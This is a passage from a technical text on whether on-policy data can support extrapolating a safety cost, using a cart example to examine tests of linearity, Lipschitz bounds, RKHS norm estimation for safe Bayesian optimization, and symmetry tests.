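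When readings are spread evenly and the bend is steady, the middle is the best place to split. Splitting the cart's range at position 1 gives slopes of 1.05 and 1.25, the same 0.2 difference as a middle split, but the test needs about four times as many readings because the slope of the short inner part is so imprecise. A known feature of the environment can justify splitting elsewhere. For example, if two sections of track meet at position 3, the analyst should probably split there.

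Policies rarely cover their region evenly. If 360 of the cart's 400 readings are in the inner half and 40 are in the outer half, the slope comparison is only as precise as it would be with 72 readings in each half. More inner readings would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 outer ones.

With several state variables, the analyst can divide the region in many ways. The held-out part should lie in the direction of the predictions that the safety argument depends on, which for position 10 means the right-hand side of the visited range. Some coefficients may also be impossible to estimate separately within one part. For example, if the cart's speed always rises in proportion to its position beyond 2 metres, the analyst can't separate the two effects using the outer readings, but can compare the two fits' predictions at the states visited there instead of comparing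 coefficients.

Variation in starting states can make the comparison more convincing. If the cart always starts at 0 and reaches the outer half only after its motor has warmed up, a difference in cost between the halves might come from temperature rather than position. If some episodes start at 3, the data also include outer readings with a cold motor, and the analyst can compare costs at the same position between the two kinds of episode. These records are still on-policy, since the starting distribution is part of the environment. But the starting positions must vary for reasons unrelated to cost. If operators start the cart at 3 only when the track is dry, a difference between the two kinds of episode might come from the track rather than the motor's temperature.

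### From the outer visited states to unvisited ones

A model that extrapolated correctly from the inner half to the outer half may still fail beyond it. However, Aguilar and colleagues offer some support for a version of the argument that success on the outer half predicts success farther out. Their method, near-boundary selection, fits several candidate models on a training range and chooses the one with the lowest error on a strip just outside it.

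The main test used a sine wave as the true function and compared four linear regressions fitted to 200 noisy points between −π and 0. Each regression used different features: sines and cosines, a polynomial of degree 7, a polynomial of degree 9, or the raw input. Selection by error on 100 points between 0 and π chose the sines and cosines in all 300 trials. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a random fifth of the training points, chose them in 244 trials and one of the polynomials in the other 56. The polynomials fit well within the training range but make large errors further outside it.

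That strip was as wide as the training range. Aguilar and colleagues also varied its width, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a strip about 1% as wide, the comparison picked the correct candidate in 60% to 72% of trials, which was worse than cross-validation. At 5%, it was right in 82% of trials with 25 points and 90% with 100, and at 20% it was right in about 99%. Accuracy depended on the size of the disagreement between the candidates on the strip, multiplied by the square root of the number of points and divided by the noise. The best width therefore depends on the candidates and the sensor.

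The same calculation shows how valuable readings just past the boundary would be for the cart. Suppose the analyst must choose between the true cost curve and its best-fitting line, both known exactly. Given 200 readings spread over positions 0 to 4, no method can guarantee being right more than about 80% of the time. About 11 readings spread over positions 4 to 5 would be just as informative, because the line and the curve separate quickly there, but they would have to come from a separate trial.

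With on-policy data, the analyst can only move the boundary inward, for example by fitting on 0 to 3 and testing on 3 to 4. For the cart, this could select the wrong model. The true cost is quadratic, but with 200 readings in total, a straight line has a lower expected error on 3 to 4 than a quadratic curve. The quadratic has one more coefficient to estimate, and the resulting prediction error grows quickly outside the fitted range. The quadratic has the lower expected error only with more than about 300 readings.

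The sine experiment also favoured the method because the correct features were among the four candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the method still chooses one, and a low error on the strip does not guarantee a low error further out. An analyst who has used the strip to choose a model needs a different region to test it.

Another problem is distance, since predicting position 4 from the inner half means going 2 metres past the data, while predicting position 10 from the whole range means going 6 metres past. With a steady bend, the first error is 0.43 and the second is 3.1, about seven times as large. A bend that causes a tolerable error in the outer half can therefore still make position 10 unsafe.

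If the analyst assumes a steady bend, they can estimate the error at position 10 by multiplying the difference between the two slopes by 15.7. The straight line predicts a cost of 11.87 there, so the cost stays below 13 only if the difference is less than about 0.072. If the true cost were straight, an equivalence test at the 5% level would need about 1,770 readings per half to show with 80% power that the difference is that small, even ignoring the uncertainty in the line. This is six times as many readings as the analyst needs to detect the cart's actual bend.

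The assumption of a steady bend also applies to unvisited positions, and comparing parts of the range from 0 to 4 cannot test it there, however many parts the analyst compares. Rowan gives an example with neural networks. Ten networks with different random starting weights learned the same function from noiseless data and agreed within the training region, but tended to disagree outside it. Enlarging the training region moved the disagreement outward without removing it.

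Rowan concludes that a model extrapolates reliably only if its mathematical form matches that of the process and the data determine its parameters, but acknowledges having no proof. On this view, extrapolation is justified mainly by prior knowledge, such as a physical law that engineers have tested in many other settings. Kepler's law is persuasive for distant planets partly because the same law of gravity applies to them. The cart's designers would need a comparable reason to believe that whatever produces the cost between 0 and 4 works the same way up to 10.

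## Testing a smoothness bound

Suppose the cart's designers stop assuming that cost follows a straight line and assume only that it never changes by more than L per metre, which allows the curve to bend. Since the cost at position 4 is 4.8, the cost at position 10 is at most 4.8 + 6L, which stays within the limit of 13 if L is no more than about 1.37. The true value of L for the whole track is 2.

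To use this argument, the designers need to know that the cost curve is nowhere steeper than 1.37. On-policy data can refute this Lipschitz bound but never establish it, because the data can only show that the curve is at least as steep as some number. If two positions have very different costs, the curve must be steep somewhere between them. But even if all the visited costs are close together, the curve may be steep between the readings or beyond them.

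### Checking a bound when the noise is limited

In *Control of nonlinear systems*, Novara and Milanese (2014) summarize a validation procedure they first published in 2004. It assumes that each reading y_t, taken at a point w_t, differs from the true function by at most ε. The feasible function set contains every function that has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and passes within ε of every reading. If this set is empty, the data contradict the assumptions.

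Nobody has to search through all these functions. The highest value that the readings allow at a point w is

f̄(w) = min over t of [y_t + ε + L · d(w, w_t)].

This is the McShane–Whitney formula with ε added, so f̄ obeys the Lipschitz bound. The set is non-empty exactly when f̄(w_t) ≥ y_t − ε at every reading. If the condition holds, f̄ itself belongs to the set. If the condition fails at some reading, another reading forces every candidate function too low to pass within ε of it. (Novara and Milanese state the condition with a strict inequality, which is sufficient.)

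In terms of pairs, the condition requires |y_s − y_t| ≤ L · d(w_s, w_t) + 2ε. The smallest L that the readings allow is therefore

L_min = max over pairs of (|y_s − y_t| − 2ε) / d(w_s, w_t),

or zero if this is negative. If the recorded positions can also be wrong by up to e, Jin and colleagues add 2e to the distance in the denominator. They also note that an analyst may leave out some readings to save computing time. This can't cause a false refutation, but it makes a real one less likely.

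The result depends heavily on ε. Suppose the cart takes 100 readings at each of positions 0 and 4, with normally distributed noise. Normal noise has no strict bound, but an error would exceed 2, or four standard deviations, in only about 1% of such records. With ε = 2, L_min is typically about 0.83. If the noise were uniform with the same standard deviation, its exact bound would be about 0.87, and using that as ε would typically give an L_min of about 1.19.

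If ε is too low, the set can be empty whatever the Lipschitz constant. With ε = 1 and normal noise, some readings at a single position will almost always differ by more than 2, so no function can pass within 1 of them all. An empty set may therefore mean that the noise bound is wrong.

### Why engineers speak of invalidating a model

Every L above L_min passes the check. If the cart's readings are consistent with 1.3, they are also consistent with 1.4, 2 and 1,000, so a pass gives no reason to prefer the value the designers need. Novara and Milanese say that one can only check whether the data invalidate the prior assumptions. Jin and colleagues call their problem model invalidation for the same reason.

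Novara and Milanese also define assumptions as "validated" whenever the feasible set is non-empty, so the term can mislead. If a safety report cites a Lipschitz constant as validated in this sense, this means only that the data do not contradict it.

They suggest a value slightly larger than L_min as a reasonable estimate of the constant, and use it to check that a controller will be stable. The check passes only if the constant is small enough, so an underestimate could make an unstable controller look stable, just as it could make position 10 look safe for the cart.

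### Lower limits for the cart

Averaging repeated readings usually gives a better lower limit when the noise is roughly normal. With n readings at each of positions a and b, and a known noise standard deviation σ, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the constant is

(ȳ_b − ȳ_a)/(b − a) − 1.645 · σ√(2/n)/(b − a),

where ȳ is the average reading at a position. With 100 readings at each position, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.071. Positions 0 and 4 are 4 metres apart, so the standard error of the slope is only about 0.018. The average slope between them is 1.2, which gives a lower limit of about 1.17.

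Comparing positions 3.5 and 4 instead reduces the lower limit to about 1.14. The curve is steeper there, with an average slope of 1.375, but dividing the same noise by half a metre gives a standard error of about 0.141.

| Positions | Average slope | Standard error | Typical 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1.200 | 0.018 | 1.17 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.300 | 0.035 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 and 4 | 1.325 | 0.047 | 1.25 |
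| 3 and 4 | 1.350 | 0.071 | 1.23 |
| 3.5 and 4 | 1.375 | 0.141 | 1.14 |
| 3.9 and 4 | 1.395 | 0.707 | 0.23 |

The best pair is about 1.5 metres apart. The analyst should choose the pair before seeing the costs, or correct for having tried several. For readings at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a Bonferroni correction for all ten pairs lowers the best limit to about 1.21.

None of these limits contradicts a constant of 1.37. The curve reaches a slope of 1.4 just before position 4, so enough data could refute L = 1.37, but no amount could refute L = 1.4. Because the margin for 1.37 is so small, a test using two positions a third of a metre apart would need about 100,000 readings at each to have 80% power. The test for an added x² term needed only about 550 readings in total to reject a straight line.

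Some analysts take the largest slope between any two readings. Without noise, this estimate is either exact or too low, but noise can make it far too high. If the cart takes 100 single readings spread evenly from 0 to 4, neighbouring readings are about 4 centimetres apart, and the largest slope between neighbours is usually above 40. Even an estimate this high is not a safe upper bound, because it reflects the sensor's noise and the spacing of the readings rather than the steepness of the track beyond position 4.

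### A confidence bound from many positions

A lower limit can also use all the positions at once. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies one for simulations with normal noise and more than three readings at each sampled point. (Despite the title, it is a lower bound on the constant.) The method works as follows:

1. For a candidate function, divide its distance from the average reading at each point by the standard error there, and add up these distances.
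2. Find the cutoff that the true function's total would exceed with probability α. With k points, this comes from the distribution of the sum of the absolute values of k independent t-distributed variables.
3. Report the smallest constant for which some function has a total at or below the cutoff.

The true function passes with probability at least 1 − α, so the reported value is at most the true constant with at least that probability. With 100 readings at each of positions 0 and 4, the method typically gives about 1.16 at the 95% level, slightly below the 1.17 from the direct calculation, because the cutoff allows for any pattern of errors at the two positions.

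Keslin aims to prove that, as the number of sampled points grows, the test eventually rejects every constant below the true one, so the lower bound converges to the true constant. The main steps are a law of large numbers that holds for all sufficiently smooth functions at once, and a lemma that every function in the rejected class has a larger expected total than the true function. The lemma requires these smoother functions to differ from the true function at the sampled points.

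The cart doesn't meet that requirement for constants between 1.4 and 2. A function with constant 1.4 can match the true cost everywhere from 0 to 4, so the bound can't converge to anything above 1.4 if all the points lie in that range. The proof also assumes independent draws, but the cart's successive positions aren't independent.

Keslin says one can't estimate an upper bound without sampling every point, but suggests that a large α makes the lower bound more likely to exceed the true constant. For the cart, a large α would mean requiring a closer fit to noisy averages. That might push the estimate above 2, but it would add no information about the track beyond position 4.

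### Spikes between the readings

A bound can also fail inside the visited range. Suppose the cart takes readings only where it stops, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the cost curve has a triangular spike centred at 2.5 that is 11 high and 20 centimetres wide. The spike raises the cost at 2.5 from about 2.8 to 13.8, which is unsafe, and the curve's slope reaches about 110. The spike doesn't change the costs at the five stopping points, so no test on these readings can detect it.

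Readings at more varied positions help, but they can still miss a narrower spike. If the cart takes 100 readings at random positions between 0 and 4, a spike 2 centimetres wide has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. The analyst can't rule out tall spikes by assuming L = 2, because that is the assumption being tested. If it held, the costs of 3.45 at position 3 and 4.8 at position 4 would keep the cost between them below about 5.13.

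Researchers who derive guarantees from Lipschitz bounds usually choose where to sample. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as dividing the states and actions into a grid, starting the system in every cell and recording what happens one step later. The Lipschitz bound then extends each result to the rest of its cell. The cart's track divides into 20 half-metre cells, and the cart's policy reaches only eight of them. A grid over six state variables, each divided into 20, would have 64 million cells. Samari and colleagues therefore consider the approach suited mainly to simulators.

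Other methods assume that the unvisited part is no steeper than the visited part. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses old operating data to design a safe starting policy. It computes the slope between pairs of data points, fits a smooth density to these slopes, and takes as the bound the highest slope at which the density exceeds a small threshold. This can correct for data that miss the steepest pairs. For the cart without noise, the true maximum slope is 1.4, but only about 1.4% of random pairs between 0 and 4 have an average slope above 1.37.

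Their guarantee also explicitly assumes that the constant within the region enclosing the samples equals the global constant. Their example, 1.5 sin(q), is steepest at q = 0, so any samples that surround zero satisfy the assumption. The cart's cost is steepest at the far end of the track, so even knowing the slopes between 0 and 4 perfectly would give a constant of 1.4 instead of 2.

### Why confidence bands can't adapt

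A confidence band is a pair of curves that should enclose the whole true curve with, say, 95% probability. Genovese and Wasserman's *Adaptive Confidence Bands* proves that, except under very restrictive assumptions, a band cannot adapt to the data so that it is narrow when the true curve is smooth and wide when it is rough. An analyst therefore generally can't avoid choosing L by estimating the curve's smoothness from the data.

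Their argument starts with a smooth curve and many copies of it, each with one small spike in a different place. If the spikes are small enough, noisy data can't reliably distinguish the smooth curve from a randomly chosen copy. A band that must cover every curve in the class with high probability therefore has to be wide enough for the spikes, even when the true curve has none.

Under a Lipschitz bound, a spike can't be both tall and narrow. A narrower spike is lower, but it also contains fewer readings that could reveal it. The tallest spike that can hide among n readings with noise of standard deviation σ has a height roughly proportional to

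(Lσ² · log n / n)^(1/3).

Genovese and Wasserman show that the expected width of any valid band is at least of this order for every curve in the class, even a flat one. A band whose width the analyst fixes in advance does about as well as one whose width depends on the data. In large samples, assuming a constant eight times as large roughly doubles the minimum width, whatever the true curve is. If the analyst assumes no smoothness, the minimum width grows slowly with the number of readings.

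The result applies to bands at the sampled points, so it holds even without extrapolation. Some methods adapt to unknown smoothness and estimate the true curve well, but the analyst can't turn those estimates into a narrow band with guaranteed coverage. Confidence sets for the average squared error can adapt, because a narrow spike barely changes an average. They are of little help with a safety limit, which applies to the highest cost.

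Genovese and Wasserman propose a weaker requirement, that a band cover either the true curve or a simpler version without isolated spikes. This may be reasonable for describing a trend, but an omitted spike could be the only unsafe place on the track. Like many analysts, they test simple models first and move to complex ones only when the simple ones fail. They note that this practice doesn't give valid inferences about the true curve. If designers test L = 1.4, fail to reject it and then compute a 95% band as if they had known L in advance, they can't claim 95% confidence.

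### Kernel norms as another measure of smoothness

Many safe-learning algorithms measure smoothness with the norm of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A kernel k(x, x′) describes how similar two points are, often falling from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The space consists of weighted sums of kernel "bumps" and the limits of such sums. For a sum f(x) = Σ a_i k(x, x_i), the norm is

‖f‖ = √(Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)).

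A function that changes a lot over a short distance has a large norm. If k(x, x) = 1, the smallest possible norm for a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at another is √(2/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the kernel's value for the two points. This minimum is about 1.4 for distant points with ρ = 0 and 10 for close points with ρ = 0.98.

A bound on the norm also limits how far apart two values can be:

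|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

Algorithms use the norm to turn a prediction into a confidence interval. Gaussian process regression gives a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) at each point. If B is at least the true function's norm, and b allows for noise, then with high probability the interval μ(x) ± (B + b)s(x) contains the function's true value at all points and times. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm from 2015, combines such intervals with a Lipschitz constant to decide which settings of a system are safe to try. If B is too small, the intervals are too narrow, and the algorithm may try an unsafe setting.

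### The objection to assuming a norm bound

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that users have no practical way to find B. The norm can be described mathematically in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has turned engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound on it. Choosing a huge B doesn't help, because the intervals can become so wide that the algorithm stops exploring. It is also hard to say what counts as huge when nobody can relate the norm to the system. Estimating B by trial and error would require experiments that already need to be safe.

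To their knowledge, every existing implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced B + b with a convenient number such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the choice of 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the true function left its interval in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, with large differences between functions. They then generated a function in the same way and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each of three settings:

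| Multiplier for the interval | Runs with an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |
| Calculated from a norm of 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |

The calculated intervals should have failed at most 1% of the time, but an incorrect norm removed most of that protection. These runs set the Lipschitz constant 10% above that of the true function, which an agent in an unknown environment can't do.

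Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant L and a noise bound E. After a reading y, LoSBO treats every cart position within (13 − y − E)/L metres of the measured position as safe. They prove that the algorithm never makes an unsafe choice if both bounds are correct. They prefer these assumptions because an engineer can interpret them as a maximum rate of change and a maximum sensor error.

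An interpretable assumption can still be wrong. Suppose the cart takes 100 readings at position 4 and uses E = 2. The lowest will typically be about 3.5. With the correct L = 2, the cart can certify positions up to about 7.7. With L = 1.4, it certifies positions up to about 9.3, although it becomes unsafe at about 9.

### Estimating the norm with random functions

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that Lipschitz constants and noise bounds are unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating a norm. They propose to estimate the norm while the agent explores:

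1. Generate 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, allowing for noise. Choose the rest of each function at random.
2. Calculate and sort their norms.
3. Discard some of the largest norms and use the largest one left as B. The number discarded depends on the desired guarantee.
4. Repeat after each new reading.

With the paper's settings, B is guaranteed to be at least the true norm with probability 90%, at a confidence level of 99%. The algorithm can discard just under 80 of the 1,000 norms. A neural network supplies a second estimate that can increase B, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this estimate.

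This method replaces the known bound with an assumption that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed, that nobody has access to the process that produced it, and that the assumption is in effect a prior belief about the function. For the cart, the random functions would agree with the data between 0 and 4. Beyond 4, their roughness would depend on the range from which the analyst draws the random weights.

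In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice, which is better than the guarantee requires. However, the test functions combined random bumps and weights, much like the random functions used for the estimate, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs on other kinds of functions.

They also tried the algorithm on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. It improved the initial policies without a safety violation. SafeOpt often violated the safety limit when the assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when it was large. On a real pendulum, the new algorithm improved a balancing controller over 30 iterations, and every experiment was safe.

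These experiments used a version that estimates separate norms in small regions around the data. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be roughest in unsafe areas, so a single norm for the whole domain could make the agent needlessly cautious. For example, a system that multiplies its state by a number a at each step settles down when a = 0.9999 but diverges when a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a can greatly change the reward. Local estimates help an agent that moves outward in small steps and collects new readings, but they are a poor basis for predicting the cost at position 10 from data below 4, because the function may become rougher beyond the last reading.

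### Estimating the norm from convergence rates

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, take a different approach for functions that can be evaluated without noise. The smallest norm among all functions in the space that match a set of exact readings can't exceed the true function's norm, so finite data alone again give only a lower bound. As the readings fill the domain more densely, this bound rises towards the true norm. Wenzel and colleagues use the rate of this rise to estimate the true norm.

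Let h be the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest reading. If the true function is somewhat smoother than membership in the space requires, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as some power of h. Their first algorithm calculates the smallest norm N(h) for a series of denser and denser grids, and fits the curve

N(h)² ≈ C − D · h^β.

Here C, D and β are constants fitted to the results. Setting h to zero gives √C as the estimated norm. The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It measures how much the fitted function changes from one grid to the next, estimates how quickly these changes shrink, and adds up all the changes still to come.

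Instead of a known bound, the method requires extra smoothness and exact, safe readings throughout the domain. The convergence theory is exact but describes the limit as h approaches zero, so applying it to a finite number of grids is partly a heuristic, as Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge. A spike that falls between the points of every grid would not affect the fitted curve.

The tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 81 × 81 points for functions of two. Sixteen combinations of function and kernel had a finite true norm that could be calculated, and both algorithms came within about 1% of it every time. The second algorithm's supposed upper bound was at least the true norm in 15 cases, but for sin(2πx) with the least smooth kernel it was 4.49873, slightly below the true 4.49880. The second algorithm therefore produces an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

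They also estimated a norm of about 45.96 for the control law of a simulated chemical reactor. They approximated the law from 50 random points and used the estimated norm to calculate error limits. The approximation stayed within those limits at every point they checked on a 100 × 100 grid. The method suits this application because a computer can calculate the control law wherever it is defined, without operating a reactor in an unsafe state. By contrast, the cart's cost readings are noisy and stop at position 4. Even without noise, a dense grid from 0 to 4 would estimate the norm of the cost curve only on that part of the track.

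## Testing a symmetry

A smoothness bound allows a range of costs at an unvisited position, but a symmetry implies a single value. For example, a mirror at position 5 implies that the cost at position 10 is zero. Two accurate readings from mirror-image positions could refute such a claim, but the cart's readings between 0 and 4 include no such pair. Several published methods would still return a result on these readings, and some of these results look like evidence about the track.

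### Where the cart goes and how the track responds

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a symmetry can fail. In distributional symmetry breaking, some states are more common in the data than their transformed versions. In functional symmetry breaking, transforming the input does not transform the response in the matching way. Photographs of coffee mugs, for example, break rotational symmetry only in the distributional sense, because most show the mug upright but a mug on its side is still a mug.

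For the cart, distributional symmetry concerns which positions it visits, and functional symmetry concerns the cost at each position. Only functional symmetry matters for predicting the cost at position 10. Either kind can hold without the other. A cart that covered the whole track evenly would have symmetric visits, even though the costs at the two ends are 0 and 15. A cart that stays between 0 and 4 has asymmetric visits, even on a track with symmetric costs.

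Lawrence and colleagues measure distributional symmetry with a classifier:

1. Split the data into two equal halves.
2. Apply a randomly chosen transformation to each item in one half. For a mirror, this means reflecting the item with probability one half and otherwise leaving it alone.
3. Train a neural network to tell which half an item came from.
4. Report its accuracy on new items prepared in the same way.

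If the visits are symmetric, no classifier can beat 0.5. For an orbit with r members, where θᵢ is the share of the data at member i, an ideal classifier's accuracy is

1 − ½ · Σ min(1/r, θᵢ).

The cart's mirror has r = 2, and all the data are on one side, so the accuracy is 1 − ½ · (½ + 0) = 0.75. This is the maximum for a mirror. Every reflected item lies beyond position 6, so the classifier recognizes all of them. It misclassifies only the items in the transformed half that stayed where they were, a quarter of the total.

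A score of 0.75 may look like strong evidence against the mirror, but the classifier never sees a cost. The score depends only on where the cart goes:

| Positions visited evenly | Ideal classifier's accuracy | Readings with a visited mirror image | Largest cost difference within a visited pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.75 | 0% | No pair |
| 0 to 6 | 0.67 | 33% | 3 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.56 | 75% | 9 |
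| 0 to 10 | 0.50 | 100% | 15 |

The score improves as the violations found in the data get larger. It is still useful as a measure of overlap, since a score near the maximum means that few readings have a mirror image that was also visited. Lawrence and colleagues use it for a similar purpose. They assume that the response is symmetric and find that several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes strongly favour certain orientations.

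More elaborate tests can also find a symmetry in the visits that the costs don't share. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (Cholaquidis, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a distribution has a mirror symmetry when the mirror's location is unknown. If the data vary by a different amount along each principal direction, at most 2^d reflections could preserve a d-dimensional distribution. The method estimates these candidates from one part of the sample and tests them on the rest. A one-dimensional version would find a mirror at position 2 for a cart that covers 0 to 4 evenly. The cart's visits are symmetric about that point, but the cost is 0 at one end of the range and 4.8 at the other.

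Adding the costs to the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) explains that the joint distribution of inputs and responses is symmetric only if both the distribution of inputs and the response to them are symmetric. A test on pairs of position and cost would therefore reject the cart's mirror symmetry just because the cart never goes beyond 4. Such a test isolates the symmetry of the costs only when the visited positions are already symmetric.

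### Testing the response alone

Let X be the visited state, or state and action, and let Y be what follows, such as a cost or the next state. The response is equivariant if, for every transformation g and every set B of possible outcomes,

P(Y ∈ B | X = x) = P(Y ∈ gB | X = gx).

If Y is a cost, the transformation leaves it unchanged, and the condition requires the same distribution of costs at x and gx. To turn this into a test, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy use three ingredients:

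- A maximal invariant M(x) is a label for the orbit of x. All members of an orbit have the same label, and different orbits have different labels. For the cart's position, |x − 5| works.
- A representative is one member chosen from each orbit, here the one on the left.
- The representative inversion τ(x) is the transformation that takes the representative to x. It is the mirror for positions on the right, and for positions on the left it does nothing.

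They prove that the response is equivariant if and only if

X is independent of τ(X)⁻¹Y, given M(X).

Applying τ(X)⁻¹ moves each response back to the representative's side. Suppose the cart moves right from 3 to 3.9, and left from 7 to 6.1. Reflecting 6.1 gives 3.9, so the two aligned responses agree. In general, once the orbit is known, the aligned response should not depend on which member the cart visited. For costs, readings at 4 and 6, which both have the label 1, should therefore have the same distribution.

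Chiu and Bloem-Reddy check the condition with an existing kernel test of conditional independence. It calculates how similar each pair of records is in state, aligned response and orbit label. It then removes the part of these similarities that the labels explain, and measures the association that remains between state and response. They ran it 1,000 times on each kind of data at a significance level of 5%:

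| Data | Records per test | Rejections of a true symmetry | Rejections of a false symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, rotations in four dimensions | 50 | 4.1% | 92.1% |
| Artificial data, reorderings of ten coordinates | 100 | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| Simulated particle collisions, rotations | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated jets of particles, changes of reference frame | 200 | 2.9% | 78.1% |

They also used satellite measurements of the Earth's magnetic field, which is roughly symmetric around the axis through the poles. With 220 readings, the test rejected symmetry around the geographic axis 12.7% of the time and around the geomagnetic axis 22.3% of the time. For two axes at right angles to the geographic one, the rates were 46.4% and 27.3%. They conclude that the field is not exactly symmetric around any of these axes, so the test often missed a real asymmetry.

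The results also depended on the kernels' widths. In most of these experiments, the usual rule for setting the widths did not give meaningful results. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy instead chose widths that worked well on training data for which they knew whether the symmetry held. An analyst with a single real log has no such data and would need to simulate logs with and without the symmetry. The test also assumes that records are independent.

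### One visited member per orbit

The independence condition holds automatically for a cart that stays between 0 and 4. Its orbit label is |x − 5| = 5 − x, which determines its position. Given the label, X is constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so the condition holds for any cost curve, including this one, which badly violates the mirror symmetry.

This is consistent with the theorem, because Chiu and Bloem-Reddy's proof establishes equivariance only up to a set of states with probability zero. Under the cart's policy, the positions beyond 4 have probability zero, so defining the costs there as mirror images of those at visited positions doesn't change the distribution of the data.

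A state-action pair that the mirror leaves unchanged, such as staying still at position 5, can still be tested on its own. In this case, the method chooses τ at random between the mirror and the identity, so independence holds only if the next position has the same distribution as its reflection.

With a finite log, the kernel test might still reject for a reason unrelated to symmetry. It compares records whose labels are similar but not identical. For example, positions 3 and 3.2 have similar labels, but their costs are 3.45 and 3.71. If the kernel is too wide, this ordinary slope can look like a difference between members of one orbit.

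Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, replaced the kernel test with one designed for symmetries. They cite a proof by Shah and Peters that a test which controls false rejections for every conditionally independent distribution has no useful power against any alternative. Their own test avoids this by holding part of the data fixed:

1. Keep each record's orbit label and aligned response.
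2. Make a randomized copy of the data. For each record, draw a transformation from those seen in the same orbit, or in nearby orbits if exact matches are rare, and apply it to the representative and the aligned response.
3. Measure the distance between the distributions of the real data and the copy.
4. Make B further pairs of copies, and measure the distance within each pair.
5. Divide one plus the number of these distances that are at least as large as the real one by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

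If the draws come from the correct distribution within each orbit, the probability of a false rejection is at most the chosen level. Chiu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on power, and this bound increases with the expected distance between the real data and the copy.

For the cart between 0 and 4, the only transformation in the data is the identity, so every copy matches the original, all the distances are equal, and the p-value is exactly 1. This is better than a spurious rejection, but a reader who saw only the p-value could mistake it for strong support for mirror symmetry.

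If the cart covers 0 to 6 evenly, only the third of its readings between 4 and 6 can contribute evidence. Near the edge of this overlap, drawing from nearby orbits might move a reading in a copy from 3.9 to 6.1, where the cart never goes. The copy would then differ from the real data even on a symmetric track. Before running the test, the analyst should drop orbits without readings on both sides, and a small margin around them. This does not bias the result, because the choice depends on positions and not on costs.

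### If the cart reached position 6

The costs of 4.8 at position 4 and 7.8 at position 6 differ by six times the standard deviation of the noise. If the analyst knows that standard deviation, a test at the 5% level with one reading at each position has about 99% power to reject mirror symmetry.

The test also needs fewer readings if the cart goes further past the mirror. The costs d metres either side of position 5 differ by 3d, so a test at one such pair of positions needs about 0.44/d² readings at each position for 80% power. If the cart went no further than 5.1, the largest difference available would be 0.3, and the test would need about 44 readings at each position.

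Showing that a difference is small requires an equivalence test, which usually needs more data. If the costs at 4 and 6 really were equal, the analyst would need about 18 readings at each position for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that they differ by less than 0.5.

If the state includes velocity, mirror-image pairs must match in velocity as well as in position and action. A cart that always travels out quickly and returns slowly passes through positions 4.5 and 5.5, but never in mirror-image states. The analyst should therefore count overlapping orbits using the full state and action.

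Under a mirror symmetry, each orbit has at most two members, so the analyst can either test the symmetry on an orbit or use it to predict the unvisited member, but not both. Readings at 4 and 6 test whether those two positions match, but the designers don't need the mirror to predict either one. The prediction for position 10 relies on the orbit of 0 and 10, which remains untested. Larger groups can allow both testing and prediction on the same orbit. Under quarter turns, most orbits have four members, so a robot that has visited three of them can test two equations and still use the symmetry to predict the fourth.

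To draw a conclusion about the untested orbit from the tested ones, the analyst needs a further assumption about how violations vary along the track. For example, if the difference between the two sides grows in proportion to their distance from the mirror, a difference of 3 at one metre becomes 15 at five metres, which happens to be correct for this track. But if the costs at 4 and 6 had matched, the analyst would have used the same assumption to predict no difference at the ends, and readings between 4 and 6 could not have shown whether that prediction was correct.

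### Counting mirrored transitions in a log

Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a simpler method for environments without randomness. An expert suggests a transformation of states and actions, and an algorithm decides whether to trust it. If the number of states is finite, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded transitions.
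2. Transform every recorded transition.
3. Calculate the share of transformed transitions that the estimated model considers certain, which means that they are already in the log.
4. If this share exceeds a threshold, accept the symmetry and add the transformed transitions to the data.

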